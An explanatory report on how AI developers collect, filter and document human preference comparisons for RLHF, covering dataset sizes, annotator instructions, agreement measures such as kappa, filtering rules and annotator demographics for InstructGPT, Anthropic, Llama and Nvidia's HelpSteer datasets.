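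Nvidia names the preference datasets it used for Nemotron 3 Nano but doesn't give a total number of comparisons. The datasets are HelpSteer3, some synthetic safety data, and the commercially licensed part of a set of 140,000 comparisons by visitors to Arena, a public model-testing site. HelpSteer3 and the Arena data could contain at most about 180,000 human comparisons, depending on how much of the Arena data Nvidia kept.

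### What a count leaves open

Comparison counts are more useful for following one developer over time than for ranking several. Within a single project, more comparisons help. Anthropic found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling brought a similar gain, and Meta's reward models were still improving when it ran out of new batches. Across developers, a larger count does not guarantee a better reward model. Nvidia's reward model for Nemotron-4 340B, which learned from the 10,000 HelpSteer2 items, had the highest accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench when the report came out. This is compatible with the other findings because Nvidia also had a very large base model and a different rating method.

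The choice of comparisons also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* describes an experiment with film reviews in which researchers generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained a small model on 175 of the resulting pairs. They used either the first 175 pairs or the 175 that a statistical method picked as most informative. The statistical method consistently gave a better balance between high reward and small drift from the starting model.

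Few reports show how many of the comparisons were on-policy. Anthropic gives the clearest breakdown:

- 86,000 comparisons involved responses from the initial model, before any preference training.
- 54,000 involved a version that wrote several answers, most often 16, and submitted the one that a preference model scored highest.
- 22,000 involved models that had already gone through RLHF and that Anthropic updated about once a week.

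Only the last group, 14% of the total, came from models trained the same way as the finished assistant. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues say only that most comparisons used responses from models trained on written demonstrations, and some used responses from models after reinforcement learning. Meta collected new comparisons before each new version of Llama 2, but its table of batches does not show which version wrote the responses in each batch. The two public datasets used for Nemotron-Cascade were older than the model, so none of their responses can have come from it.

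Developers also rarely make clear how much data they discarded. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data should expect to discard more of the early batches, and data worth millions of dollars probably never reach a final model. A published count could refer to the comparisons a company bought, those that passed its checks or those it used in the last training run. *Nemotron-Cascade* is unusual in reporting counts from before and after a filtering step. Removing pairs that annotators had rated as about equal cut HelpSteer3 from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. Meta's stricter rule for Llama 3 may have removed a much larger share, particularly if near-ties became more common as the model improved, as they had with Llama 2.

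A comparison can come from one person's judgment or from several people's. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with less data, uses a dataset called MultiPref, in which two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers judged each comparison. For training, the researchers picked one of the four judgments at random to imitate typical RLHF data. A dataset of 10,000 such comparisons would contain 40,000 judgments, and a developer could reasonably report either number.

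Extra judgments make each comparison more reliable. If each annotator independently has a 73% chance of picking the better response, a majority of three will pick it 82% of the time. Cohere used a majority vote of at least three annotators for its preference data on tool use, but it does not separate these comparisons from the others in its overall figures.

### Have counts become rarer?

Developers were already leaving out the size of their preference data before Meta published its account of Llama 2. Four months earlier, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe its dataset. Google's *Gemini* (2023), published later that year, explains that human raters compared candidate responses for qualities such as creativity, safety and factuality, but doesn't give the amount of data. The RLHF passage in Google's *Gemma* (2024) also mentions preference pairs from human raters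 without a count, although the same report gives the approximate number of prompts in its human evaluations. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives even less detail, describing the reward models' training data only as "human feedback data".

Other companies described their preference data in equally general terms in 2025. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon says only that its reward model is based on human preference data before describing the training algorithms. ByteDance describes its rating scale in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), but not how many responses annotators compared at a time, so readers could not work out the number of pairs even if they knew the number of prompts. Apple reports in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) that it collected "a large volume" of preference data. Apple was evidently willing to publish the sizes of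 other datasets, since the same document lists 175 million web documents that combine images and text, and 13.4 trillion tokens for its server model's text training.

The strongest evidence of a decline in disclosure comes from companies that once gave figures. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2022 but give none for their current models. Meta gave an exact count for Llama 2 and percentages for Llama 3, then published no long technical report for Llama 4. Google shows no comparable change because its first Gemini report already lacked a count.

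Nvidia and Cohere kept publishing figures through 2025, but Nvidia's mostly describe public datasets, and Cohere's combine human and machine labels. The most recent figure in the table for a large, private set of purely human comparisons that a company collected for its own model is Meta's, from 2023.

The table is too small to show how quickly the practice has declined across the industry. It leaves out important families of open models, including Qwen, Kimi and GLM. It may also make the early years look more open than they were, because the InstructGPT, Anthropic and Llama 2 papers became standard references partly for their unusual detail.

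## What do reports say about how comparisons are collected?

A model can learn different things from two datasets of the same size, depending on how the comparisons were collected. A developer has to decide who writes the prompts, which models answer them, how many responses each annotator sees, how annotators record their preferences, and what to tell them "better" means. The system cards for the leading closed models describe none of these decisions, so outsiders depend on older reports and on smaller or academic projects. The table covers four well-documented projects by large developers.

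| Choice | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly customers | Annotators, in conversation | Annotators, in conversation | Annotators, in conversation |
| Source of the responses | Mostly models trained on written demonstrations | One model or two | Two variants of the model | Two different models |
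| Responses shown | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scale | Ranking, with ties | Eight points, no tie | Four levels of preference | Four levels of preference |
| Editing | None reported | For some annotators, late in the project | None reported | Yes, after the choice |
| Repetition | Some data from later models | Roughly weekly model updates for five weeks | Weekly batches, five successive versions | Six rounds |

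### Who writes the prompts

Customers' prompts keep the data close to real use, but OpenAI had few at first because people rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had annotators write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions followed by worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once it had customers' prompts, OpenAI took at most 200 from each user so that no single customer could dominate the data.

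Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what the writer wanted, as annotators do when they judge answers to a stranger's prompt. But annotators who write their own prompts may invent requests that few users would make, and the developer can influence which topics they choose. Anthropic let its crowd workers talk to the model about anything, but it sent its regular workers lists of ideas, such as asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta.

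Lambert raises another concern, inspired by InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward flattery. A developer could have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but this makes live conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

For the multi-turn conversations in its HelpSteer3 comparisons, Nvidia had models write new versions of the assistant's earlier turns, then asked annotators to judge only the last response (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). This avoided live conversations, but a user's follow-up message may refer to an answer that the annotator never sees.

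### Which models answer, and how many responses annotators see

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gave annotators several models after each round. The models differed in their training data and methods, which made the responses more varied and let Meta include models that specialized in particular skills. Meta built a coding specialist by copying the partly trained model and training the copy on a further trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It made a multilingual specialist in a similar way and used it to collect better annotations in languages other than English until the main model had finished its first stage of training.

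The specialists probably gave annotators better answers to choose from, but their responses were only loosely on-policy for the model Meta released. Meta's table of comparisons doesn't list the source model, so readers can't tell how many came from specialists. Nvidia went further for HelpSteer3 and drew responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, pairing responses from two different models each time. That suits a public dataset, which has no single model to be on-policy for.

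OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster, while Meta had them compare two at a time so that they could cover more varied prompts. Before ranking the responses, OpenAI's annotators scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dropped an earlier question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

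### Scales and edited responses

Llama 2's annotators had to pick a winner and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these levels in training by adding a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The margin in the training loss was larger for clear preferences than for weak ones. With a margin of 1, a one-point lead for the chosen response gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew, and used the preference levels only to decide which comparisons to keep. Meta also renamed the lowest level "marginally better", so annotators no longer had an option labelled "unsure".

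For comparisons about safety, Llama 2's annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons, so a reader who saw only which response annotators preferred could mistake an unsafe response for an example of safe behaviour.

Anthropic gave crowd workers an eight-point scale with no button for a tie, and instructed them to press a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its dataset, so pressing one of the innermost buttons effectively removed the pair. Nvidia's annotators could reject a pair explicitly by marking neither response as valid.

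*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an academic framework for simulating RLHF, told annotators to choose "slightly better" when two responses barely differed, for instance only in punctuation. About 18% of the choices were of this kind. The main experiments treated them exactly like clear preferences, so a difference in punctuation could count as much as a factual error.

When Llama 3's annotators improved a response they had chosen, they either rewrote it themselves or told the model what to fix, so the top response in such a ranking might be the work of a person, a model or both. Two years earlier, Anthropic had some of its workers edit responses. It assumed that each edit was better than the original and stored the two versions as a comparison, in place of the worker's choice between the two model responses. Less than 10% of the comparisons from the last stage, or fewer than about 2,200, were made this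 way. They look like any other comparisons, although nobody was asked to choose between the two texts.

### Why developers collect data in rounds

Meta kept collecting comparisons of responses from the latest versions of Llama 2. Training changes a language model's responses, so a reward model trained on old comparisons gradually becomes less accurate at scoring them.

The newest data alone are not always enough. Meta trained Llama 2 on its own best-scoring responses as well as on comparisons. For the third version, Meta took these responses only from the second, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best responses from all earlier versions.

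For Llama 3, Meta also made the prompts more complex between rounds in areas where the model lagged, and gave annotators regular feedback on their work. Comparisons from the first and sixth rounds therefore differ in difficulty, in how much feedback the annotators had received, and in which models wrote the responses.

### What developers told annotators to put first

InstructGPT's guidelines are the best-known public example of instructions to annotators. They asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each term. A helpful response, for example, answers the question that the user meant to ask and does not ramble. For most tasks, annotators had to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could make an exception only if all of these conditions held:

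- one response was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice or loan applications.

If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators had to judge which was more likely to harm the user and mark a tie if this was unclear. For borderline cases, the guidelines suggested that annotators imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

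The published instructions are for the final evaluations of the finished model. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues say only that helpfulness came first, and do not give the full instructions. Suppose a user asks how to stop taking a medicine, and one answer is thorough but contains an error, while the other is accurate but thin. Under the evaluation guidelines, an annotator should prefer the thin answer, because the exception does not cover medical advice. An annotator labelling training data could reasonably have picked the thorough one, so the published guidelines do not show how annotators judged the comparisons the model learned from.

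OpenAI cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, but it had not decided how to train for them. A model trained to put harmlessness first must sometimes refuse requests, and the right threshold for refusing depends on where a customer uses the model. The team also worried that the model would learn to refuse innocent requests.

Anthropic's paper from the same year describes a lighter approach, in which crowd workers mostly used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". The longer instructions were more directive than this description suggests. They included sample answers with verdicts such as "great response" and "terrible response", and a warning never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics.

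To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic told workers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful response. This instruction applies to tens of thousands of comparisons. A developer who took "chosen" to mean "better" in these records would train a model to be harmful.

### Later guidelines

Under public guidelines written since then, annotators often judge by personal taste. *AlpacaFarm* told annotators to decide based on "your own preference". Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, defined the more "helpful" answer as the one the annotator personally found more useful. Lambert based the instructions partly on OpenAI's guidelines but included no rule about truthfulness or harm. Annotators could do light research on an unfamiliar topic or skip the task.

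Nvidia published the guidelines for HelpSteer3 along with the dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a series of reward models, describes rules that vary with the type of task and with how objective and controversial the question is. Annotators discarded pairs for which they could not determine a preference. They could consult search engines and models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so a label entered by a person may partly reflect another company's model.

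Data vendors also publish templates for their clients. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* state that the project aims to learn which responses people prefer and why, then describe the expected behaviour as helpful, accurate and safe. These aims can conflict, since people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

Instructions for commercial models are much harder to find. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes them as "normally never seen outside the lab". OpenAI put its full guidelines for InstructGPT online but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered and published a copy.

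### Whose judgment does a comparison express?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply independent evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority of their own, so that their decisions bind the developer. The questions in the table are Coyne's examples of wording that suggests each role.

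| Role | Suitable question | Suitable annotators | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would | It can overrule them freely |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant knowledge | It should reconsider its own view |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative group, or good judges of its views | It should reconsider its view of the community |
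| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative group | It has a reason to comply anyway |

Most annotators might reject a response because it quotes a swear word from a popular song. If they were asked to apply company policy, the developer may decide that they misread the policy and correct the labels. If they were asked to report what the public finds offensive, their labels are evidence of public opinion, and the developer would be wrong to erase them. If they were representatives with a say over the model's behaviour, the developer should follow their decision even if it disagrees. The stored comparisons would be identical in all three cases, so readers need the annotators' instructions to know which case applies.

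Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also selected annotators partly for agreement with their own labels. Anthropic's 2022 project is an example of evidence, since Anthropic left the terms open to interpretation and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne notes that Anthropic reduced its workers' independence by discussing hard cases with them, and the sample verdicts in its instructions would have had a similar effect. Coyne's examples of authority come from research systems, such as one that lets a developer choose which groups of people should decide a result, and in what proportions.

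Some combinations of roles do not work. Annotators have no authority independent of the designers if the designers select them for agreement and overrule them when they disagree. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards, but they are compatible if the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views. Authority and evidence combine more easily, as in a jury, whose verdict counts both because it tends to be right and because of how its members were chosen.

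Vague instructions may lead annotators to adopt different roles within one project. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, which does not specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is limited evidence against Coyne, because people can feel sure of a task while interpreting it differently, and about half the team did not answer. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement among annotators, but offers no experiment and calls for research on how instructions affect annotators' choices.

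The roles also affect who is responsible for a model's behaviour. A developer that credits its annotators with independent judgment can seem less responsible for the result, even if it kept control throughout. Coyne compares this to laundering. Meta exercised this kind of control over its Llama 2 safety data by leaving out every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. That is reasonable if annotators were applying Meta's standard, but presenting the remaining data as a record of what people prefer would be misleading.

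Asking annotators "Which response do you prefer?" can give them authority only if they are representative and the developer accepts their decisions. Readers therefore need to know what the developer asked, how it chose the annotators, and what it did with judgments it disliked.

### A typical vendor contract

Many developers buy comparisons from data vendors. Lambert gives a rare public description of how this works, based on experience as a buyer. The developer and vendor first agree on instructions, often in long documents full of priorities and corner cases. The developer has to book specialists in high demand, such as mathematicians and programmers, weeks ahead.

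A typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Lambert's example is a small contract worth around $500,000, and larger ones vary a lot. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, when the buyer checks the data and the two sides refine the goals and methods. Buyers often throw away the batches from these weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

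On this schedule, the buyer needs working training and evaluation systems before the first delivery to give the vendor useful feedback in time. An inexperienced team may find in the last weeks that its model has not improved, but still have to collect comparisons of responses from a model it does not trust. Delaying the work is difficult because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance.

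Some projects calibrate annotators before collecting preference data. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that every annotator first rated and ranked 100 examples that already had reference answers. Annotators then received individual reports and discussed their errors in groups. This makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply the team's judgment to more examples, but if the team wanted independent evidence about Polish speakers' preferences, the training could remove some of the differences the team was trying to measure.

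The instructions usually change during a project too. Mercor warns clients in its guide *Writing great instructions* that the workflow almost always changes, often because the first few tasks reveal inconsistencies. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions when they proved confusing and as the team better understood what it wanted to measure. A dataset can therefore contain comparisons made under several definitions of "better". Discarding the early batches removes some of the oldest comparisons, but a reader who has only the final instructions can't tell which of the rest followed an earlier version.

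## What do reports say about filtering and agreement?

The crudest way to filter preference data is to discard a vendor's early batches. Developers also remove prompts before annotation, and comparisons and annotators afterwards. Some use a model's scores to decide what to keep. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and few reports give filtering rules precise enough for others to apply. The current documents from OpenAI and Anthropic name types of filter but don't give thresholds or the amount of data removed.

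### Filtering prompts

OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT are much clearer. Besides capping prompts at 200 per customer, Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts and dropped prompts that shared a "long common prefix" with another. They also kept each customer's prompts in a single split of the data, so the model was never tested on prompts from a customer whose other prompts it had trained on. Another team could copy the cap exactly but not the rule on duplicates, because the paper does not define "long". For example, if two requests to summarize different articles opened with the same 20 words, a strict version of the rule would keep only one.

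For HelpSteer3, Nvidia had annotators do part of the filtering. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* list flags, any one of which took a task out of the dataset. They include:

- real people's personal data;
- requests for more than 2,000 words;
- questions that need information from after July 2024;
- requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice;
- requests for unsafe content.

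Annotators had to flag potentially unsafe tasks regardless of the user's purpose. Examples in the guidelines include a novelist who wants bomb ingredients for a fictional prison escape and a request for a dialogue between a psychologist and a patient with self-harm tendencies. Nvidia had already screened out potentially unsafe tasks with "a combination of automated and manual approaches", a description too vague for others to reproduce the screening.

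If annotators followed these rules, HelpSteer3 contains almost no evidence of how people want a model to answer medical questions or handle dangerous requests. A developer who trains on it needs another source for those cases, such as the synthetic safety data that Nvidia added for Nemotron 3 Nano. A reader told only that the data had been "filtered for safety" might assume that training on the comparisons teaches a model to behave safely.

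### Filtering comparisons

Developers most often filter out near-ties, pairs in which annotators only slightly preferred one response. For Llama 3, Meta discarded samples with "similar responses". This apparently refers to its rule of training only on the top two levels of preference, but the phrase could also describe a check for overlapping text. Such a check would remove nearly identical answers that differ in one decisive fact and keep very different poems that are equally good.

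Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give a rule that needs no interpretation. At Nvidia's request, three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team then processed each task in three steps:

1. Keep the three judgments closest to one another.
2. Drop the task if those three are spread over more than two points.
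3. Average the three, round to the nearest whole number, and drop the task if the result is 0.

In the paper's example, four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three answers, −1, 2 and 3, differ by up to four points, so the task is removed. Judgments of −1, −1 and 1 pass the second step, but their average of −0.33 rounds to 0, so the third step removes the task.

These steps remove any comparison based on three judgments unless all three favour the same response. Because the scale has no zero, three judgments that favour different responses but lie within two points of each other must be a mix of −1s and 1s, and the average of any such mix rounds to 0.

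Other annotators may have disagreed, however. If five people answer −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2, the closest three are 1, 1 and 2. The stored result shows only that the second response is slightly better, not that two people clearly preferred the first.

The third step also misses some ties. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators who thought two responses were tied were to "slightly prefer the shorter one". If three annotators all see a tie and follow this instruction, their unanimous slight preference passes the filter and trains the reward model to favour shorter responses.

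Nvidia also changed how it handled very bad responses. For HelpSteer3, it removed the whole comparison if even one vote was that neither response was valid, whereas the earlier team appears to have dropped only that vote.

### Filtering annotators

OpenAI screened people before they labelled training data for InstructGPT. It measured how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses. It also scored their written answers to sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The paper gives "soft" cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

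Annotators for Nvidia's first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, the vendor removed the work of annotators it deemed "untrusted" and of those who consistently had low agreement with others (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives no threshold for either criterion.

Removing annotators for low agreement can exclude careful people as well as careless ones, because someone who reads closely but has an unusual idea of helpfulness can have the same agreement score as someone who clicks at random. Asking annotators to judge some items twice would help to tell them apart, because only the random clicker is likely to contradict their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000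 project.

### Filtering by a model's score

For HelpSteer2, Nvidia had one of its language models rate the complexity of each prompt on a five-point scale. It then sampled prompts by level, giving the highest level twice the weight of each other level. The most complex prompts would therefore make up a third of the sample.

That rule selects prompts before people judge anything. For Command A, Cohere used models after annotation, moving samples to its lower-quality set if reward models contradicted the annotators. DeepSeek also filtered preference pairs for R1 by score, but a model had labelled those pairs. A filter like Cohere's can catch annotators' mistakes, but it can also remove the comparisons from which a reward model would learn most, since those are where people disagree with existing models.

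### Who agreed with whom

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also measured agreement within a second group, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test and produced no training data. They agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening test selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers and sensitivity to harmful text, neither of which guarantees that annotators will agree among themselves. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

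In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic reports that its researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time on average, and that it did not filter workers by agreement. This figure measures something different from OpenAI's, so it does not show that Anthropic's workers were less careful than OpenAI's. Workers can agree closely with one another and still differ from the researchers, especially when the researchers have let them decide for themselves what "helpful" means.

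All these figures are raw percentages, which depend heavily on how common each answer is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Suppose two annotators work through 100 items in each of two tasks.

| | Choosing the better response | Flagging unsafe responses |
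|---|---|---|
| How often each annotator gives each answer | A 50 times, B 50 times | "Unsafe" 10 times, "safe" 90 times |
| Items with the same answer | 84 | 84 (82 "safe", 2 "unsafe") |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Raw agreement is 84% in both tasks. In the second, the two annotators flagged 18 responses between them, but both flagged only two of these. Two people who each flagged 10 responses at random would agree almost as often. So if a developer reports only "84% agreement" on safety labels, its annotators could still hardly ever flag the same response.

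Chance-corrected figures still depend on which items people judge. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many annotators and missing answers. The researchers chose 50 questions on which two models gave opposite labels, so agreement may be low partly because the questions were hard.

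Nvidia uses a weighted version of kappa in which the penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the distance between two answers. A disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 is penalized 16 times as heavily as one between 0 and 1. This suits ratings, but −1 and 1 are neighbouring options on the preference scale, so the penalty is small when two annotators slightly prefer opposite responses. Nvidia's figures therefore can't be compared with the kappa of about 0.45 implied by InstructGPT's raw agreement.

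### Nvidia's figures before and after filtering

The two papers on HelpSteer2 are unusual in giving agreement at several stages. The table shows weighted kappa throughout.

| Data | At the start | Partway | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, ratings of coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
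| HelpSteer3-Preference | Not given | 0.890, with ties still included | Not given |

For HelpSteer2, three annotators first rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. Responses averaged 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. Nvidia kept only the three annotations that agreed most. It also clarified the guidelines during the work, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and people at the vendor reviewed every annotation at least twice. By then, agreement on helpfulness had reached 0.706. It rose to 0.791 after Nvidia dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points.

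In total, Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

HelpSteer2-Preference dropped about 10% of its comparison tasks because annotators disagreed widely, then 22% of the rest because the average rating rounded to 0. The final 7,118 comparisons imply about 10,100 tasks before these two filters and 9,125 after the first. Together, the filters removed about 30% of the tasks before training.

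Much of the rise in agreement follows from the filtering method. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the three closest judgments would produce perfect agreement by chance. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's six-point scale, and most tasks had fewer than five annotators. But no annotator reconsidered an answer, so the increase from 0.489 to 0.878 came entirely from discarding judgments and tasks. The original 0.489 is therefore a better guide to how often people agreed than 0.878, which describes only the consistency of the data that were kept.

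Some evidence suggests that the extra care improved the data. A Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 also used responses from stronger models and included longer conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

HelpSteer3 applied nearly the same rules to a much larger dataset, but its description of the data gives agreement only after filtering and omits how much Nvidia discarded. The paper compares its agreement of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. The like-for-like figure for HelpSteer2-Preference is 0.843, which, like HelpSteer3's, was calculated with ties included.

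The HelpSteer3 judgments also varied by task. On general, scientific and coding tasks, annotators most often judged one response "better" than the other, while on multilingual tasks their verdicts clustered around a tie. The paper suggests that Scale AI, the vendor for the first group, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, because Scale AI also supplied HelpSteer2-Preference, where verdicts clustered around a tie, and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. Dropping ties will remove a larger share of the multilingual comparisons than of the others, which shifts the training data towards English.

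### When a filter changes the majority verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two public datasets and found that a filter can change majority verdicts. The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for model responses in conversations. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

In their first test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

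The percentages are less reliable than the examples. In PRISM, the rate was 55% in a robustness check that counted far more pairs. In PluriHarms, only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to use, and four of these differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children a predator wanted to approach. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

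To study filtering, the team used a second measure: the variance of an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in the random sets. The team split the PluriHarms annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group. They counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

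The paper's appendix suggests that removing inconsistent annotators flipped fewer majority verdicts than the reported 18.6%. Of 150 verdicts, 17 (11%) changed when all five annotators came from the consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28 (18.7%), so the reported figure seems to add up the flips from two opposite filters. The reported 13.2-point shift in mean ratings is likewise the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

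The measure is open to challenge because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, from benign to extreme. An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme will have high variance and may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will look reliable. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. If so, the filter partly selects for a stricter attitude to harm, which a developer could adopt unintentionally.

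None of this gives a flip rate for the private data of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. PluriHarms contains ratings of prompts, not comparisons between responses. Almost two thirds of its prompts come from the three middle levels of harm, where a small change in ratings can reverse a majority. Its annotators came from an online research platform and lacked the training that vendors often provide. Few developers would discard half of their annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether their filter would produce a better reward model. An outsider would need a company's judgments from before and after filtering to measure the effect of its filter.

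## What do reports say about who the annotators are?

Even a complete set of unfiltered judgments would record only the preferences of one group of people. InstructGPT is again the best-documented case. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor.

### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it used the screening question about topics and cultural groups to try to build a team that covered a broad range of both. This relies on candidates to assess their own knowledge. A person may also know which words offend a group without sharing the group's idea of a good answer.

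The researchers kept the team of contractors small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. To save money, they assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

The 19 people who answered OpenAI's voluntary, anonymous survey also gave details about themselves.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other |
| Age | 74% under 35; nobody 65 or over |
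| Education | 53% undergraduate degree, 37% master's degree, 11% high school |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, 5% from each of seven other countries |
| Ethnicity (the answers add up to more than 100%) | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian |

The percentages make the group look larger than it was. The nationality figures fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. Ten people gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian", but only the four Filipinos had a Southeast Asian nationality. The published ethnicity categories include none for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshi and Indian annotators probably picked the nearest label.

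Eight of the 18 people who gave their gender in the survey were women. The other 22 people on the 40-person team didn't give theirs, so the team could include anywhere from 8 to 30 women (20% to 75%), though the extremes are unlikely.

A survey from one project is also an unreliable guide to who the annotators are on the next, even at the same company. Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI surveyed 21 annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied a similar method to summaries. They were more likely to be white and American than the InstructGPT annotators.

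Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, and they avoid presenting it as a model of human values in general. The annotators chose between responses, but the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's social networks. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they call their annotators "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

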